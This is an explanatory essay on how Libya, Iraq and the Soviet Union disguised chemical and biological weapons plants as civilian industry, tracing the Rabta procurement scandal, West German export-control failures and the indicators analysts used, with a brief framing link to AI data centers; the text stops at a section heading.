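# Weapons Plants Disguised as Civilian Industry: Rabta, Al Hakam and the Lessons for AI Data Centers

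## What it means to hide a weapons plant as civilian industry

At the end of the 1980s, Libya was building a large plant called Pharma-150 at Rabta, an industrial site in the desert about 40 miles southwest of Tripoli. Libya said the plant would make medicines. US officials said it was about to make mustard gas, which blisters skin and lungs, and possibly the nerve agent sarin. The Los Angeles Times article *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task* reported both claims and how hard it was to tell from outside which was true. Hart and Kile's *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* reports that in 2004 Libya declared a disused chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Later that year, Libya won approval to convert a former mustard gas plant there to making medicines, the use it had claimed for the site all along.

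Like Libya, Iraq and the Soviet Union hid weapons work behind civilian industry. Iraq presented a plant that made anthrax as an animal feed factory, and the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons research through a medicines industry. In each case outsiders had to judge whether a factory's stated purpose was its real one, usually before anyone could go inside. Commercial data centers may pose a similar problem, because the same computer chips can run an AI model that answers customers' questions or train a powerful new one.

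Equipment, materials, knowledge or a whole plant are dual-use if they can be used for both civilian and weapons purposes. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) start from the observation that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so states want to curb the weapons without giving up the civilian goods. A precursor, a chemical from which weapons makers produce a chemical agent, often has ordinary industrial uses as well. A fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms, can be used to make vaccines, feed or weapons.

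A cover is the civilian identity that a state gives to a facility that does, or is meant to do, prohibited work. A plant can therefore have a cover for years before it produces anything. An indicator is an observable sign that makes prohibited work more likely, without proving it. The more often a sign also appears at legitimate plants, the weaker it is as an indicator. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the 1970s, tall ventilation stacks and large air filters helped analysts pick out chemical weapons plants in photographs. After environmental and workplace rules tightened, ordinary chemical plants installed the same equipment, and these features lost most of their value as indicators.

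Suppose, for illustration, that one chemical plant in a thousand makes weapons, that nine in ten weapons plants have big air filters, and that one in ten ordinary plants has them too. Then only about one in 110 of the plants with big filters makes weapons. If eight in ten ordinary plants have the filters, the figure drops to about one in 890, hardly better than the odds of picking a weapons plant at random. This is why analysts judged a plant by a whole package of indicators, as they told the paper.

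It is also why false alarms happen, in which an innocent facility is judged to be doing prohibited work. West Germany's foreign intelligence service believed for more than five years that Libya had a chemical weapons plant near Abu Kammash, which German firms had equipped. It formally withdrew that assessment on 13 October 1988, according to Zanders (1990) in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*. The withdrawal did not establish that the site was innocent, but nobody seems to have revived the assessment. Less than three months later, Washington went public with its accusations about Rabta, and Zanders wonders how far the earlier embarrassment made Bonn slow to act.

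### Four forms of cover

The simplest cover is a false civilian label on a weapons plant, as at Rabta and at Al Hakam, which Iraq presented as a feed plant. The claimed civilian production is mostly fictional, so an inspector can learn a lot by asking to see the product and meet its buyers.

That question is much less useful when a state puts a weapons section inside a working civilian plant. Tucker and Vogel (2000) report that Kazakhstan's government had only recently learned, years after independence, of an abandoned Soviet chemical weapons production facility on its territory, at the Pavlodar Chemical Plant. The goods and customers of such a plant may all be genuine, but they prove nothing about the rest of the site. An inspector needs access to the whole site, and preferably a material balance, which compares what the facility received with what it can show it used, lost or still holds.

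Sometimes a civilian ministry or agency runs weapons sites. The Soviet organization Biopreparat was formally part of a civilian microbiology agency, but according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Ministry of Defense paid for it and its head held the rank of lieutenant general. Zilinskas, a specialist in biological weapons, notes that the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture had its own weapons program against animals and plants. The evidence of such an organization's military purpose lies in who funds and commands it, which a visitor to a laboratory doesn't see.

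Finally, a state may keep a civilian plant ready for conversion. The map of Soviet installations in *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet program, has a symbol for a "reserve mobilization facility", a site to be activated in time of war. Britain and the United States reportedly thought Libya had set up certain farm and pharmaceutical facilities "with biological weapons also in mind" (quoted in Hart and Kile). In peacetime such a plant may do nothing forbidden, so sampling would find no agent. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) estimated in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* that some multipurpose chemical plants could switch to nerve agents in weeks or months. It also pointed out that some civilian biological facilities are inherently capable of illegal work. Whether a plant is on standby for war or merely capable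 of conversion depends on the state's plans, so the evidence would be in documents.

### Why a cover and not pure secrecy

A state could try to keep the plant's existence secret, and this can work. Western intelligence agencies missed Iraq's program to enrich uranium with electromagnets until the Gulf War of 1991. But hiding it was expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment put Iraq's nuclear spending at 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal program carried out in the open, partly because of the secrecy, but also because Iraq was pursuing several enrichment methods at once and wanted more than one or two bombs.

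A chemical or biological weapons plant is hard to keep secret when the state building it depends on imports. Zanders described the spread of chemical weapons in the 1980s as a flow of precursors, technology and expertise from industrial to industrializing countries, nearly all of it with legitimate uses. A state that depends on that flow has to order equipment from foreign firms and bring in foreign technicians. It also needs a power supply and a site big enough for satellites to see. If the state relies on secrecy alone, it has to hide each of these separately, and each is damaging if discovered. A civilian label lets the state explain all of them at once.

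A 1983 sale to Iraq shows how well the explanation could work on a supplier. The Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum delivered 500 tons of a mustard gas precursor through a Dutch firm, whose documents gave Baghdad as the destination. Iraq said the precursor was for agricultural chemicals. A company vice-president later told a Belgian parliamentary committee that orders of 500 to 3,000 tons of such compounds were not uncommon in that trade, and the committee did not dispute that the purpose had looked legitimate. An American pesticide researcher whom Zanders cites doubted that farming used the chemical at all. A specialist might therefore have caught the deception, but Belgium had no export controls on chemicals at the time and no one was obliged to consult one. Phillips stopped further deliveries in 1984, once it knew that Iraq was using mustard gas.

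The civilian label also hides a weapons plant among many real civilian plants. By the Office of Technology Assessment's count, civilian chemical plants are hundreds of times more numerous than nuclear facilities. But the office found in 1993 that developing countries seldom had legitimate facilities working with dangerous biological agents, apart from a few vaccine factories, so a large fermentation plant there stood out more than a pesticide plant did.

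Libya offers a rough comparison between the two approaches. From the early 1990s there were allegations that it had, or was building, underground chemical weapons plants at Sebha and Tarhunah. When Libya opened its program, British and US officials apparently found neither, and Libya declared neither. The production plant it did declare was at Rabta, a named facility in full view. One country is not enough to settle the question, and any such comparison leaves out hidden plants that were never found.

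A civilian cover has its own drawbacks. Once a state has announced a medicine factory, people can reasonably ask for a tour or a price list, and they become suspicious if the state refuses.

### The rules a cover had to get past

How convincing a cover must be depends on what is forbidden and who can inspect the site. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Libya joined on 29 December 1971, with the reservation that the Protocol would not bind it against states that did not adhere to it. Building Rabta therefore broke no chemical weapons treaty to which Libya belonged. In the 1980s, Libya's claim that the plant made medicine had to satisfy suppliers, export officials and foreign governments, but no inspectorate could demand entry.

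The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force from 1975, went further and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it while starting a massive expansion of its program, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Libya joined in 1982. Talks on a protocol to strengthen the convention stopped indefinitely in 2001. When Libya gave up its weapons, international bodies checked its nuclear and chemical declarations on the ground, but the other parties to the biological treaty had to rely on what Libya, Britain and the United States told them.

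After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had a much harder time disguising weapons plants. That April, Security Council Resolution 687 required it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles and to give them up under international supervision. A declaration here is a state's formal statement to inspectors of what a facility is and does. The resolution also created UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission, which inspected those programs until 1998. Al Hakam's cover story, that it made animal feed, now had to convince inspectors who had the right to count the equipment and question the staff.

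The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997, extended inspection to every member state. It bans making, possessing and using chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2002) called its verification the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty, since it covers civilian as well as government facilities. Private chemical companies have to declare their production, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* explains, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may examine those declarations and visit their plants.

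Even this regime has weaknesses, some of which come from the needs of legitimate industry. The Congressional Research Service reported concern about US provisions that let the President block challenge inspections (those requested by another member state) and that forbid the OPCW to send chemical samples abroad for analysis. The provisions are meant to protect national security and trade secrets, but they can also help a weapons plant avoid detection.

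### A ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by intent rather than by a list of forbidden chemicals. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Article II covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industrial, agricultural, medical and pharmaceutical ones, as well as law enforcement and protection against toxic chemicals. The convention's three schedules do list specific chemicals, but they serve to direct declarations and inspections. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* makes clear that a chemical intended for a weapon counts as a chemical weapon whether or not it appears on the schedules.

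A list of banned chemicals would go out of date as chemists find new poisons, and The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives the wish to cover future chemicals as one motive for judging chemicals by their intended use instead. A list would also deal badly with substances such as chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's schedules. Industry uses chlorine all over the world, yet it has also been used as a weapon in recent years, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out. Countries would not sign a treaty that banned chlorine outright, but a treaty that ignored it would leave its use as a weapon legal. Libya applied the intended-use rule in its 2004 declaration, which included about 2,000 tonnes of precursors that were on no schedule because it had meant them for weapons.

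Libya volunteered that, however. Under a rule about purpose, the same tank of chemicals can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it, and a state that hides its intentions can claim the civilian purpose its cover suggests. Had the treaty banned certain substances outright, a medicine label would be no defense to possessing them. The nuclear treaty comes closer to that model. A member without nuclear weapons may not run a plant that handles nuclear material outside international safeguards, with a narrow exception for uses such as submarine reactors, so a secret plant points to a violation. Nuclear programs have used civilian fronts too, but mainly to keep inspectors out, since an innocent-looking name does not excuse undeclared enrichment. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that nobody can infer intent directly from a chemical plant's capability, and Hart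 and Kile write that intent is often the main difficulty in judging whether a state is keeping its commitments.

The protection is far from complete. Sarin has almost no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it in a plant's pipes can have little doubt about its purpose. The treaty also counts as a production facility any equipment "designed, constructed or used" to make the worst agents, above a small capacity, so a plant that has never run can still be a violation. Article II also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with its permitted purpose. If a state says its precursor is for pesticide, an inspector can work out how much pesticide there should be and check whether it exists.

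Hart and Kile record a worry that declarations and inspections since 1997 have concentrated on the scheduled chemicals, which would mean that the ban covers more than is checked. Biological work is even harder to check, because vaccine research and weapons research start from the same skills and laboratory methods. Hart and Kile thought it would probably be impossible to tell whether a Libyan biological program had been defensive, and so lawful, without access to internal policy papers.

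An inspector who suspects a cover rarely has those papers, but can check what the state must do or show to maintain its civilian story: the purchases that equip the plant, the site, any events staged for outsiders, the product the state claims to make, and the people who work there.

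## How Libya bought the Rabta plant as a medicine factory

Iraq tried to buy a pesticide factory before Libya sought its medicine factory. According to Zanders, Iraqi officials apparently approached the American firm Pfaudler late in 1975, and they signed a protocol in January 1976. The project ended because the Iraqis didn't want to build a pilot plant first. They then tried the British company ICI and eventually signed with an Italian firm. Skipping the pilot plant is slightly odd for a buyer who means to sell pesticide, though an impatient ministry might do it too. In March 1984 the CIA reported that Karl Kolb, a West German laboratory supplier, had delivered a complete pesticide plant that helped Iraq work toward making nerve gas, probably without Kolb's knowledge. The company had obtained every export license it needed.

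A country that buys pesticide plants can plausibly order pesticide ingredients. In 1983 the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum sold Iraq 500 tons of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, and the quantity was probably the best clue to its purpose. The vice-president who called such orders common was speaking of sulfur compounds in general. Stanford Fertig, an American researcher who doubted the agricultural use, said that sales for other purposes came to a few tens of tons at a time. If he was right, Iraq bought perhaps ten times the normal amount.

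Belgium put thiodiglycol under export license in June 1984, but officials still had trouble recognizing it. After the newspaper *De Morgen* exposed the Iraqi sale in February 1986, a Flemish member of the European Parliament asked the economics minister about export controls. The minister replied that "T.D.G." stood for tertiary diglycol, which was not on the control list and therefore needed no license.

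### One project name, two sites

In mid-1984 Ihsan Barbouti, an Iraqi-born engineer in London, asked Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the head of a chemical company in the West German town of Lahr, for help with a "multi-purpose" chemical plant for a project called Pharma 150. Hippenstiel admitted this at his trial six years later, according to *Libya Chemical Facilities*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonproliferation organization. Barbouti's group of companies, Ihsan Barbouti International (IBI), was the intermediary between Libya and the European suppliers. It had branches in most industrial countries, though Zanders writes that many were only mailing addresses. US officials said that the Frankfurt office existed solely to manage the building of Rabta.

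Accounts of the contracts disagree. The best evidence comes from a report that West Germany's federal government gave parliament on 15 February 1989 (Bundesregierung, 1989). It includes a dated list of the tips federal agencies had received since 1980 and how they handled each one. Customs auditors who examined the books of Hippenstiel's company, Imhausen-Chemie, found a November 1984 contract with a Hong Kong firm, the Pen-Tsao-Materia-Medica-Center. Imhausen sold Pen Tsao the know-how for a multipurpose plant to make fine chemicals and pharmaceutical ingredients, at a price of 32.4 million marks. Zanders, who relied on press reports, writes that Imhausen set up Pen Tsao only in April 1987. The auditors' date is more credible because they worked from the books and because a diplomatic cable of July 1985 already mentions a Hong Kong contract.

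Pen Tsao was hardly an independent customer, since it shared a Hong Kong office with Imhausen's largest shareholder. The BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, also noted that the two firms had staff in common.

Zanders reports that Imhausen did build the Hong Kong plant, on an industrial estate, and that it and the Libyan project were both called Pharma 150. A supplier who checked would have found a real building site. The shared name also made it harder to tell which site a document described. In December 1988 customs officers seized four boxes of papers about Pharma 150 from an informant, and they couldn't tell from a first reading where the project was.

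In November 1988 the BND reported that Imhausen delivered plant components nominally to Pen Tsao, that a Belgian firm carried them, and that someone changed the declared destination at sea. Customs could never confirm the change of destination, because the tips gave no date, place or name. Zanders describes one such voyage in February 1986, when the *Wilhelm Schulte* left Hamburg with Hong Kong as its declared destination, then loaded chemicals in Antwerp. The Antwerp trader Cross Link is believed to have sent that cargo to Tripoli, and its owner, Jozef Gedopt, allegedly falsified the freight papers at Barbouti's request. Belgium at the time required no authorization for chemicals in transit. It also accepted "Destination sea" on transit documents, because cargoes such as crude oil often change owners during a voyage. Customs officers physically checked no more than 2% of shipments.

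### What the suppliers said they believed

Most of the supplying firms explained their role only after the scandal broke, when all of them had reason to claim ignorance. The accounts below come from Zanders and NTI, which both rely heavily on press reports.

| Firm | What it supplied | What it said it believed | What bears on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salzgitter Industriebau, owned by the West German state | Pipes and electrical equipment, and according to the BND also plans | That it was equipping a pharmaceutical unit for Imhausen's Hong Kong subsidiary | It first denied drawing up the plans. It later emerged that it had met Imhausen several times about construction in Libya |
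| Siemens | An electronic control system, sold to an Imhausen subsidiary | That the system was for a plant in Hong Kong | Imhausen's subsidiary stood between Siemens and the real customer |
| Alfred Teves | Industrial cooling equipment | That Hong Kong was the final destination | The buyer was IBI's Frankfurt office |
| Japan Steel Works | Machine tools for a metalworking shop | That the tools were for a desalination plant | The shop stood beside the chemical plant |
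| Toshiba | The shop's electrical system | That it had supplied general-purpose equipment unconnected with chemical weapons | Japanese workers could not enter the chemical plant |

Salzgitter's claim is the weakest, because the firm had discussed construction in Libya and can't easily say it thought only of Hong Kong. NTI dates Salzgitter's contract for the plans to 1989, which must be wrong, since the BND described the plant as almost finished in October 1988. Siemens's claim is easier to believe. The BND doubted that two large subcontractors, which the government's report does not name, had known where their products would end up.

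The desalination story had some basis. Another German company, Preussag, said it had sold Libya a seawater desalination plant about five kilometers from Rabta, as well as a pumping station. A Japanese engineer who heard that the machine tools were for a desalination project could therefore have found one nearby. To doubt the story, he would have needed to ask why the project required its own metalworking shop.

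Few people could see the whole order. After reading the seized papers, the BND concluded that IBI had handled the finances and bought even the small parts, while Imhausen and its branches had helped plan all 30 buildings. A single subcontractor dealt with only one item, such as a cooling unit or a control cabinet, that a medicine factory would normally buy. An investigator could learn far more from the middlemen's files, because the middlemen had to record the orders together.

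### The tip of July 1985

The purchasing cover nearly failed in its first year. On 5 July 1985 the West German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip from a non-Eastern source. The source said that Imhausen had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical project and that a German state-owned company was taking part. According to the source, the customer wanted glass pipes instead of steel and was keeping the site secret, and experts working on the job doubted that the plant was for Hong Kong. The source mentioned Libya as the real destination. The embassy called all this conjecture and asked for the utmost discretion.

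Nearly every element of the tip later turned out to be right, but it was dropped within two weeks after two checks. The federal office that issued export licenses found no applications from Imhausen, even for Hong Kong. The BND replied that it had no information. It added that Imhausen, like many German firms, had the skills to build a weapons plant, and that glass pipes were no sign of weapons production.

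The BND had a point about the pipes, because other corrosive chemicals also require resistant equipment. But its reply, as the Bundesregierung summarizes it, does not address the secrecy about the site, which was the stronger indicator. Commercial firms have little reason to hide a factory's address from the people designing it. The chronology records no further action on the cable. It does record that in November 1988 the BND told the government it had known nothing of German firms' involvement before that summer, although the Foreign Office had sent it the cable three years earlier.

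Other agencies also dropped leads. In October 1986 a foreign partner service asked the domestic intelligence agency about IBI's Frankfurt office, because the firm was reportedly building a microbiological research center in Libya. The agency saw no link to terrorism, so it did not store the information or pass it on. In March 1988 customs investigators heard that IBI might be involved in illegal technology transfer. The Frankfurt customs office sent them an extract from the commercial register, which listed IBI as a dealer in know-how and industrial plants and did not mention Libya or chemicals. The investigators closed the case within days.

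### What Bonn wanted to prove

By 3 August 1987 the BND thought, partly because of a satellite photograph, that the new complex at Rabta was very probably a chemical weapons plant. So Bonn later hesitated mostly over whether German firms had helped and, if so, whether they had broken German law.

The evidence on whether West German companies were involved was contradictory. In January 1988 the BND reported that Japanese, Koreans, Poles and East Germans had worked on the plant, but no West German company. A week later the embassy in Tripoli wrote that the equipment had come mainly through Switzerland, with German middlemen and firms reportedly involved. In May an American newspaper named Imhausen and another German firm as suppliers of pumps and reactors. The finance ministry declined to audit them, saying the newspaper had not specified exactly what they had exported or how it related to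 weapons. The government did not consider its information concrete enough for a targeted preliminary investigation until 15 July 1988, when a friendly intelligence service named IBI, Pen Tsao and Imhausen together.

Bonn claimed to require "schlüssige Indizien", or conclusive indications, before taking legal action or making public statements. It argued that acting on mere suspicion would expose citizens to prejudgment, with serious personal and economic consequences. This is an ordinary safeguard in a criminal case, but Bonn also applied it to what ministers could say about Libya, so a question about a foreign weapons program had to wait for the case against a German company.

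Even conclusive evidence might not have been enough, because much of what Imhausen did was legal. Technical plans needed no export license unless they went to the Eastern bloc, and a German engineer could help build a chemical weapons plant abroad without committing an offense. In February 1989 the government believed that even the plant's control unit could have gone to Libya without a license when it left Germany. But prosecutors later suspected that taking the unit, a Siemens "Teleperm M", to Libya without a license had broken the rules on chemical plants, according to a government answer to the Bundestag, the West German parliament.

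Those rules were stricter than most. Since August 1984, West Germany had required licenses for chemical plants and parts "suited" to making warfare agents. Before that, it had controlled only equipment specially constructed for making them. Sellers could no longer avoid the requirement by pointing to a civilian use, but the change did little against Imhausen as long as auditors could find only know-how in its exports.

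The main criminal provision, Section 34 of the Foreign Trade Act, also required proof that an illegal export had done actual harm, such as seriously disturbing West Germany's foreign relations. The Foreign Office certified such a disturbance on 19 January 1989, after the quarrel with Washington had become public. Certifying one would have been hard while the matter was still confidential.

Bonn also had evidence that it could not use. On 24 November 1988 the BND told ministers that it stood by its information on Imhausen but that the information could not be used in court because its sources had to be protected. It did not say, for example, how its partners had learned that Imhausen employees had helped at Rabta in August 1988, possibly by repairing damage. American experts came to Bonn on 22 December, showed photographs and described an accident at the plant that August. They were sure that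 it was a weapons plant and that Imhausen had planned it, but they had no specific evidence against German firms. The Germans asked for a written analysis and an analyst who could testify.

Zanders, citing the arms trade specialist Michael Brzoska, adds explanations that the government was less likely to offer: weak laws, economic interest and a fear of losing export markets. The licensing office had about 80 people for some 80,000 applications a year, or about four per person per working day, and few had the technical expertise to judge them. Zanders also thinks that American conduct toward Libya, including the bombing of Tripoli in 1986, made German officials more skeptical of American claims. In January 1989 a motion in the Bundestag regretted the government's "contradictory and incomplete" information on the affair. The government insisted that it had followed up every suspicion, but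 conceded that it could probably have acted sooner if agencies had shared what they knew about sensitive deliveries.

### From the briefing in Washington to the trial

Chancellor Helmut Kohl first received a summary of the intelligence on 20 October 1988. On 15 November, in Washington, the CIA director told him and his foreign minister that German companies, including Imhausen and IBI, were involved. Kohl promised a rapid investigation. But customs investigators kept their inquiry covert because they feared an open one would warn the firms, and they hoped an informant with access to IBI's papers would help them.

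The informant handed over many documents, but they contained little that a prosecutor could use. A folder he delivered on 14 December held specifications for Pharma 150 and a letter linking Imhausen with IBI. The boxes that followed held records of goods such as wall modules and windows, which needed no license. In January officers seized two further lots of twelve boxes. One lot contained old shoes and rubbish from a move, along with building plans and a telex from Gedopt's shipping firm about a delivery of thiodiglycol from Hong Kong to Libya. The customs institute found no proof of an illegal German export in these papers.

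The same papers were much more useful for working out what Rabta was for. Freight documents gave Tripoli as the port of destination, although they seldom listed the containers' contents. The spaces for the firms' names on the plans for Pharma 150 were blank. The BND also found safety features that a medicine factory would not need, and plans for a metalworking plant apparently designed to make hollow bodies, presumably shells and bombs. By late January it had concluded from the plans that Pharma 150 was a chemical weapons plant. But the plans did not show that Imhausen had shipped a particular controlled item to Libya, and customs still lacked that evidence.

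On 29 December the finance ministry ordered an open audit of Imhausen, because imminent press reports had made it pointless to keep the investigation secret. Earlier publicity may already have harmed it. The BND had heard that a *New York Times* report of 24 December 1987 on Libya's chemical weapons prompted Imhausen employees to move papers abroad in the spring of 1988, but customs could not confirm this.

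The audit began on 2 January 1989. Its final result, on 18 January, was that Imhausen had legally sold know-how to Hong Kong, with no sign that the know-how had reached Libya or that any plant had been exported. The books recorded the cover story, so an audit limited to them would confirm it. Prosecutors in Offenburg had thought on 2 January that there were insufficient grounds for a formal investigation, but they opened one on 13 January. On 25 January they searched three companies and several other premises and collected about 75 removal boxes of documents. Belgian police had arrested Gedopt on 11 January, but for suspected forgery and tax evasion, because he could not be charged under Belgian law for the shipments themselves.

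Hippenstiel pleaded guilty in June 1990 to breaking export and tax laws, and on 27 June the court sentenced him to five years in prison. NTI, citing newspaper coverage of the trial, says he had secretly sold Libya a chemical plant for $150 million. That is many times the 32.4 million marks in the Hong Kong contract, but the two figures may not cover the same things, because the audit had found only the sale of know-how. Hippenstiel did not admit that the plant was for weapons, though the prosecution said it had no other purpose. His plea therefore refutes the Hong Kong story but does not establish what the plant was for, which has to be shown from other evidence.

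### Export controls as a source of evidence

Export licensing lets a government block sales and gives investigators a record, made before the goods leave, of who is selling what to whom. The record only helps if the law covers the sale. In 1985 and again in 1988, West German officials looked for license applications from Imhausen and found none. They couldn't tell whether the firm was innocent, was exporting goods that needed no license, or was breaking the law.

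The German government's proposals of February 1989 were meant to give officials more information about sensitive exports. Firms would have to report transactions involving equipment, documents and technology for chemical, biological or nuclear production, so that officials could start checking before any export took place. The licensing office and customs investigators would gain access to export declarations, which until then had been used mainly for border clearance and statistics. Firms would need a license to export know-how for chemical and biological plants to most of the world. They would also need one to arrange trades in sensitive goods between two foreign countries when the goods never entered Germany. The government exempted members of the OECD, a group of mostly Western industrial countries, because the volume of trade among them was too large to control.

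Prosecutors would also no longer have to prove that an illegal export had harmed foreign relations, and the maximum prison term under Section 34 would rise from three years to five. Helping to make chemical or biological weapons would become a crime for Germans at home or abroad, with a sentence of two to 15 years. Another idea was to check some exported plants on site. A German plant builder had already agreed to monitor a pesticide project, so an outsider could see the plant after delivery, when the buyer could still convert it.

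The reforms came piecemeal. Some measures took effect on 1 April 1989, and in October Bonn began requiring licenses for another 17 chemicals. The broader bill, which included the ban on working for foreign weapons programs, missed its deadline of 1 January 1990. Zanders reports that critics blamed delaying tactics by the governing Christian Democrats. Belgium was quicker to close the transit gap. From 20 December 1989 it required licenses for the transit of nine precursors, with exceptions mainly for allied and neighboring countries, and identified the chemicals by international customs codes as well as by name. The European Community adopted a regulation on chemical exports on 20 February 1989, almost five years after France, Greece and Denmark had blocked an earlier version.

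Governments can stop a sale on evidence too weak for a conviction. By Zanders's count, from 1984 to early 1990 only one company in the countries that coordinated their chemical export controls lost a court case over such exports. The Dutch trader Melchemie had sent controlled chemicals to Iraq and paid a fine of 100,000 guilders. Over the same period, governments quietly talked companies out of deals. For example, a Dutch subsidiary of a British firm planned a pesticide plant in Iran that would process a key precursor of the nerve agent VX. Washington lobbied against the sale, the Dutch government intervened under a promise of confidentiality, and the sale collapsed without anyone having to prove what Iran intended. Because this standard of evidence was lower, some of the canceled plants may really have been for pesticide.

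Tighter law did not stop Libya from buying equipment. *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996), the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, concerns three Germans who allegedly obtained Siemens Teleperm control systems through a web of firms between 1990 and 1993 and sent them to Libya, possibly for a suspected underground plant at Tarhunah. NTI reports that the three faced charges in August 1996. The purchases could be evidence that Libya had acquired equipment, but not that it had a working plant.

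## What gave Rabta away before anyone inspected it

The middlemen's papers gave German officials good evidence of Rabta's purpose, but only in the winter of 1988 to 1989, a year after Washington first publicly accused Libya. Until then, most governments and newspapers had to judge the plant by what satellites, visitors or economists could observe. Some signs American officials cited, such as missiles around the site, suggested only that it had a military use. Signs that the plant handled poisonous chemicals were more specific, but ordinary factories increasingly had the same equipment.

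### Missiles, desert and a machine shop

Anti-aircraft missiles surrounded the plant. William Burns, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told reporters in January 1989 that if Libya was telling the truth, this was "the most heavily defended pharmaceutical plant in the world." He was probably right, but medicine factories in other countries are a poor comparison because American planes had bombed Tripoli in April 1986. After that, Libya might well have put missiles around any expensive new factory.

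American officials did not say how Libya defended its other large civilian projects, which would have been more useful to know. Terrill comes closest to an answer in *Libya and the Quest for Chemical Weapons*. He writes that the defenses at Rabta far exceeded what is normal for economic targets, though he allows that states do protect some of those. He also notes that the missiles were in place before President Reagan talked of attacking the plant in December 1988, so Reagan's threats can't explain them, but the 1986 American raid on Libya still could. Even if the missiles showed that the site was military, they would suit a factory for ordinary shells as well as one for gas.

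The location is an even weaker sign. Kyle Olson, an analyst at the American chemical manufacturers' trade association, asked why anyone would build a medicine factory "out in the east end of nowhere." But Rabta is about 40 miles from the capital, in a country that is mostly desert, and a planner might prefer to keep any chemical plant away from a city. Ihsan Barbouti, the middleman, said in January 1989 that he had laid out Rabta as an industrial complex with a foundry, a plastics workshop and warehouses, to free Libya from dependence on Western technology. He had every reason to offer an innocent account, but satellite pictures published in magazines that month showed the chemical plant as a fairly small part of a larger site, according to a news chronology printed in the same bulletin as Kamal's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1989).

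The shop next door is harder to explain as civilian. CIA director William Webster identified it as a facility for making bomb casings, and the Los Angeles Times reported that foreign technicians who had worked at Rabta had corroborated the American view of it. Machine tools can make pump housings as well as casings, and Barbouti said his were for the heavy machinery that Libya's desalination scheme needed. An oil state with big water projects could use such a shop, and it would naturally be near other workshops in an industrial complex. But having the shop beside a chemical plant counted against Libya, because a chemical weapon needs both a filling and a container. To settle the matter, an investigator would have needed to know which parts the shop was equipped to make. The Germans got some idea of that from the seized plans, which the public had not seen.

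### Signs of poisonous chemistry

By the late 1980s, stricter rules had led ordinary chemical plants to install tall stacks and large air filters, so these no longer distinguished a weapons plant. The same rules had led them to install glass-lined reaction vessels and pumps with double or triple seals against leaks, so equipment that had once been unusual could mislead even someone who got inside.

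American officials also watched for imports of corrosion-resistant equipment such as glass-lined piping, though the BND had decided in 1985 that this piping was no sign of weapons work. The officials considered certain exotic alloys stronger evidence, because making sarin destroys even glass linings and they thought a developing country would seldom import such metals for anything else. This was a good test, but they declined to tell reporters whether Libya had bought the alloys.

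Worker protection was probably the best sign. An unnamed government analyst told the newspaper that chemical weapon agents are 10 to 1,000 times as toxic as pesticides, so a plant making them needs isolated pipes and valves and rubber suits for its workers. He conceded that modern pesticide plants take similar precautions, but said there was still "a discernible difference." A medicine factory would need such measures even less than a pesticide plant, unless it handled very poisonous ingredients. But a satellite can't see how a valve is sealed, so someone who had been inside or had the drawings had to report it.

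### Size, packaging and the market for medicines

Washington emphasized Rabta's size because armies need poison by the ton, whereas medicine factories are usually small. Webster told the Senate in March 1989 that the plant's capacity was "far more than Col. Kadafi could ever need or use," according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). He meant that Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, might share the output with other radical governments. But if the plant was too big for Libya's army as well as its hospitals, its size alone was poor evidence of which one it was meant to supply.

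Nobody knew the plant's capacity either. The chronology published with Kamal's article cites the *New York Times* for a figure of 10 to 40 tons a day, while Terrill cites the same newspaper for 10 to 40 tons a month. Israeli reports put it at up to 42 tons a day, according to a July 1990 *Marine Corps Gazette* article reproduced on GulfLINK (1996), a US Defense Department website. A plant making 40 tons a day would have matched the Soviet Union's declared stock of 50,000 tons in about three and a half years. By March 1990, American intelligence estimated that Rabta had made roughly 30 tons in total, less than one day's output at the highest Israeli figure. The plant had only just started, so this doesn't prove that its capacity was small, but it does suggest that the highest estimates deserved little weight.

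Weapons plants also tend to lack steel drums and other packaging, analysts told the Los Angeles Times. They were describing such plants in general, not reporting findings from Rabta. A factory that hasn't opened may have no packaging either, so the lack of it is suspicious only after some months of claimed production.

The plant's doubtful business case was another sign, but taken alone it was very weak evidence. Olson doubted that it made sense for Libya to enter what he called an oversaturated world market, and a private investor would probably have agreed. But Libya had oil money, and unprofitable state factories are common because governments often pay extra to make at home what they could import more cheaply.

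A more searching economic question was which medicines the plant would make. Libyan media said that Algeria's health minister, who visited on 26 December 1988, had seen production lines for apparently 50 drugs. In March 1990 an American terrorism expert challenged Libya's ambassador to the UN, Ali Treiki, on television to name the plant's products. Treiki couldn't, and said that he was no expert, according to Zanders. An ambassador might not know, but the dispute was by then more than two years old, and he could easily have brought a list of medicines.

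### Why officials judged by the package

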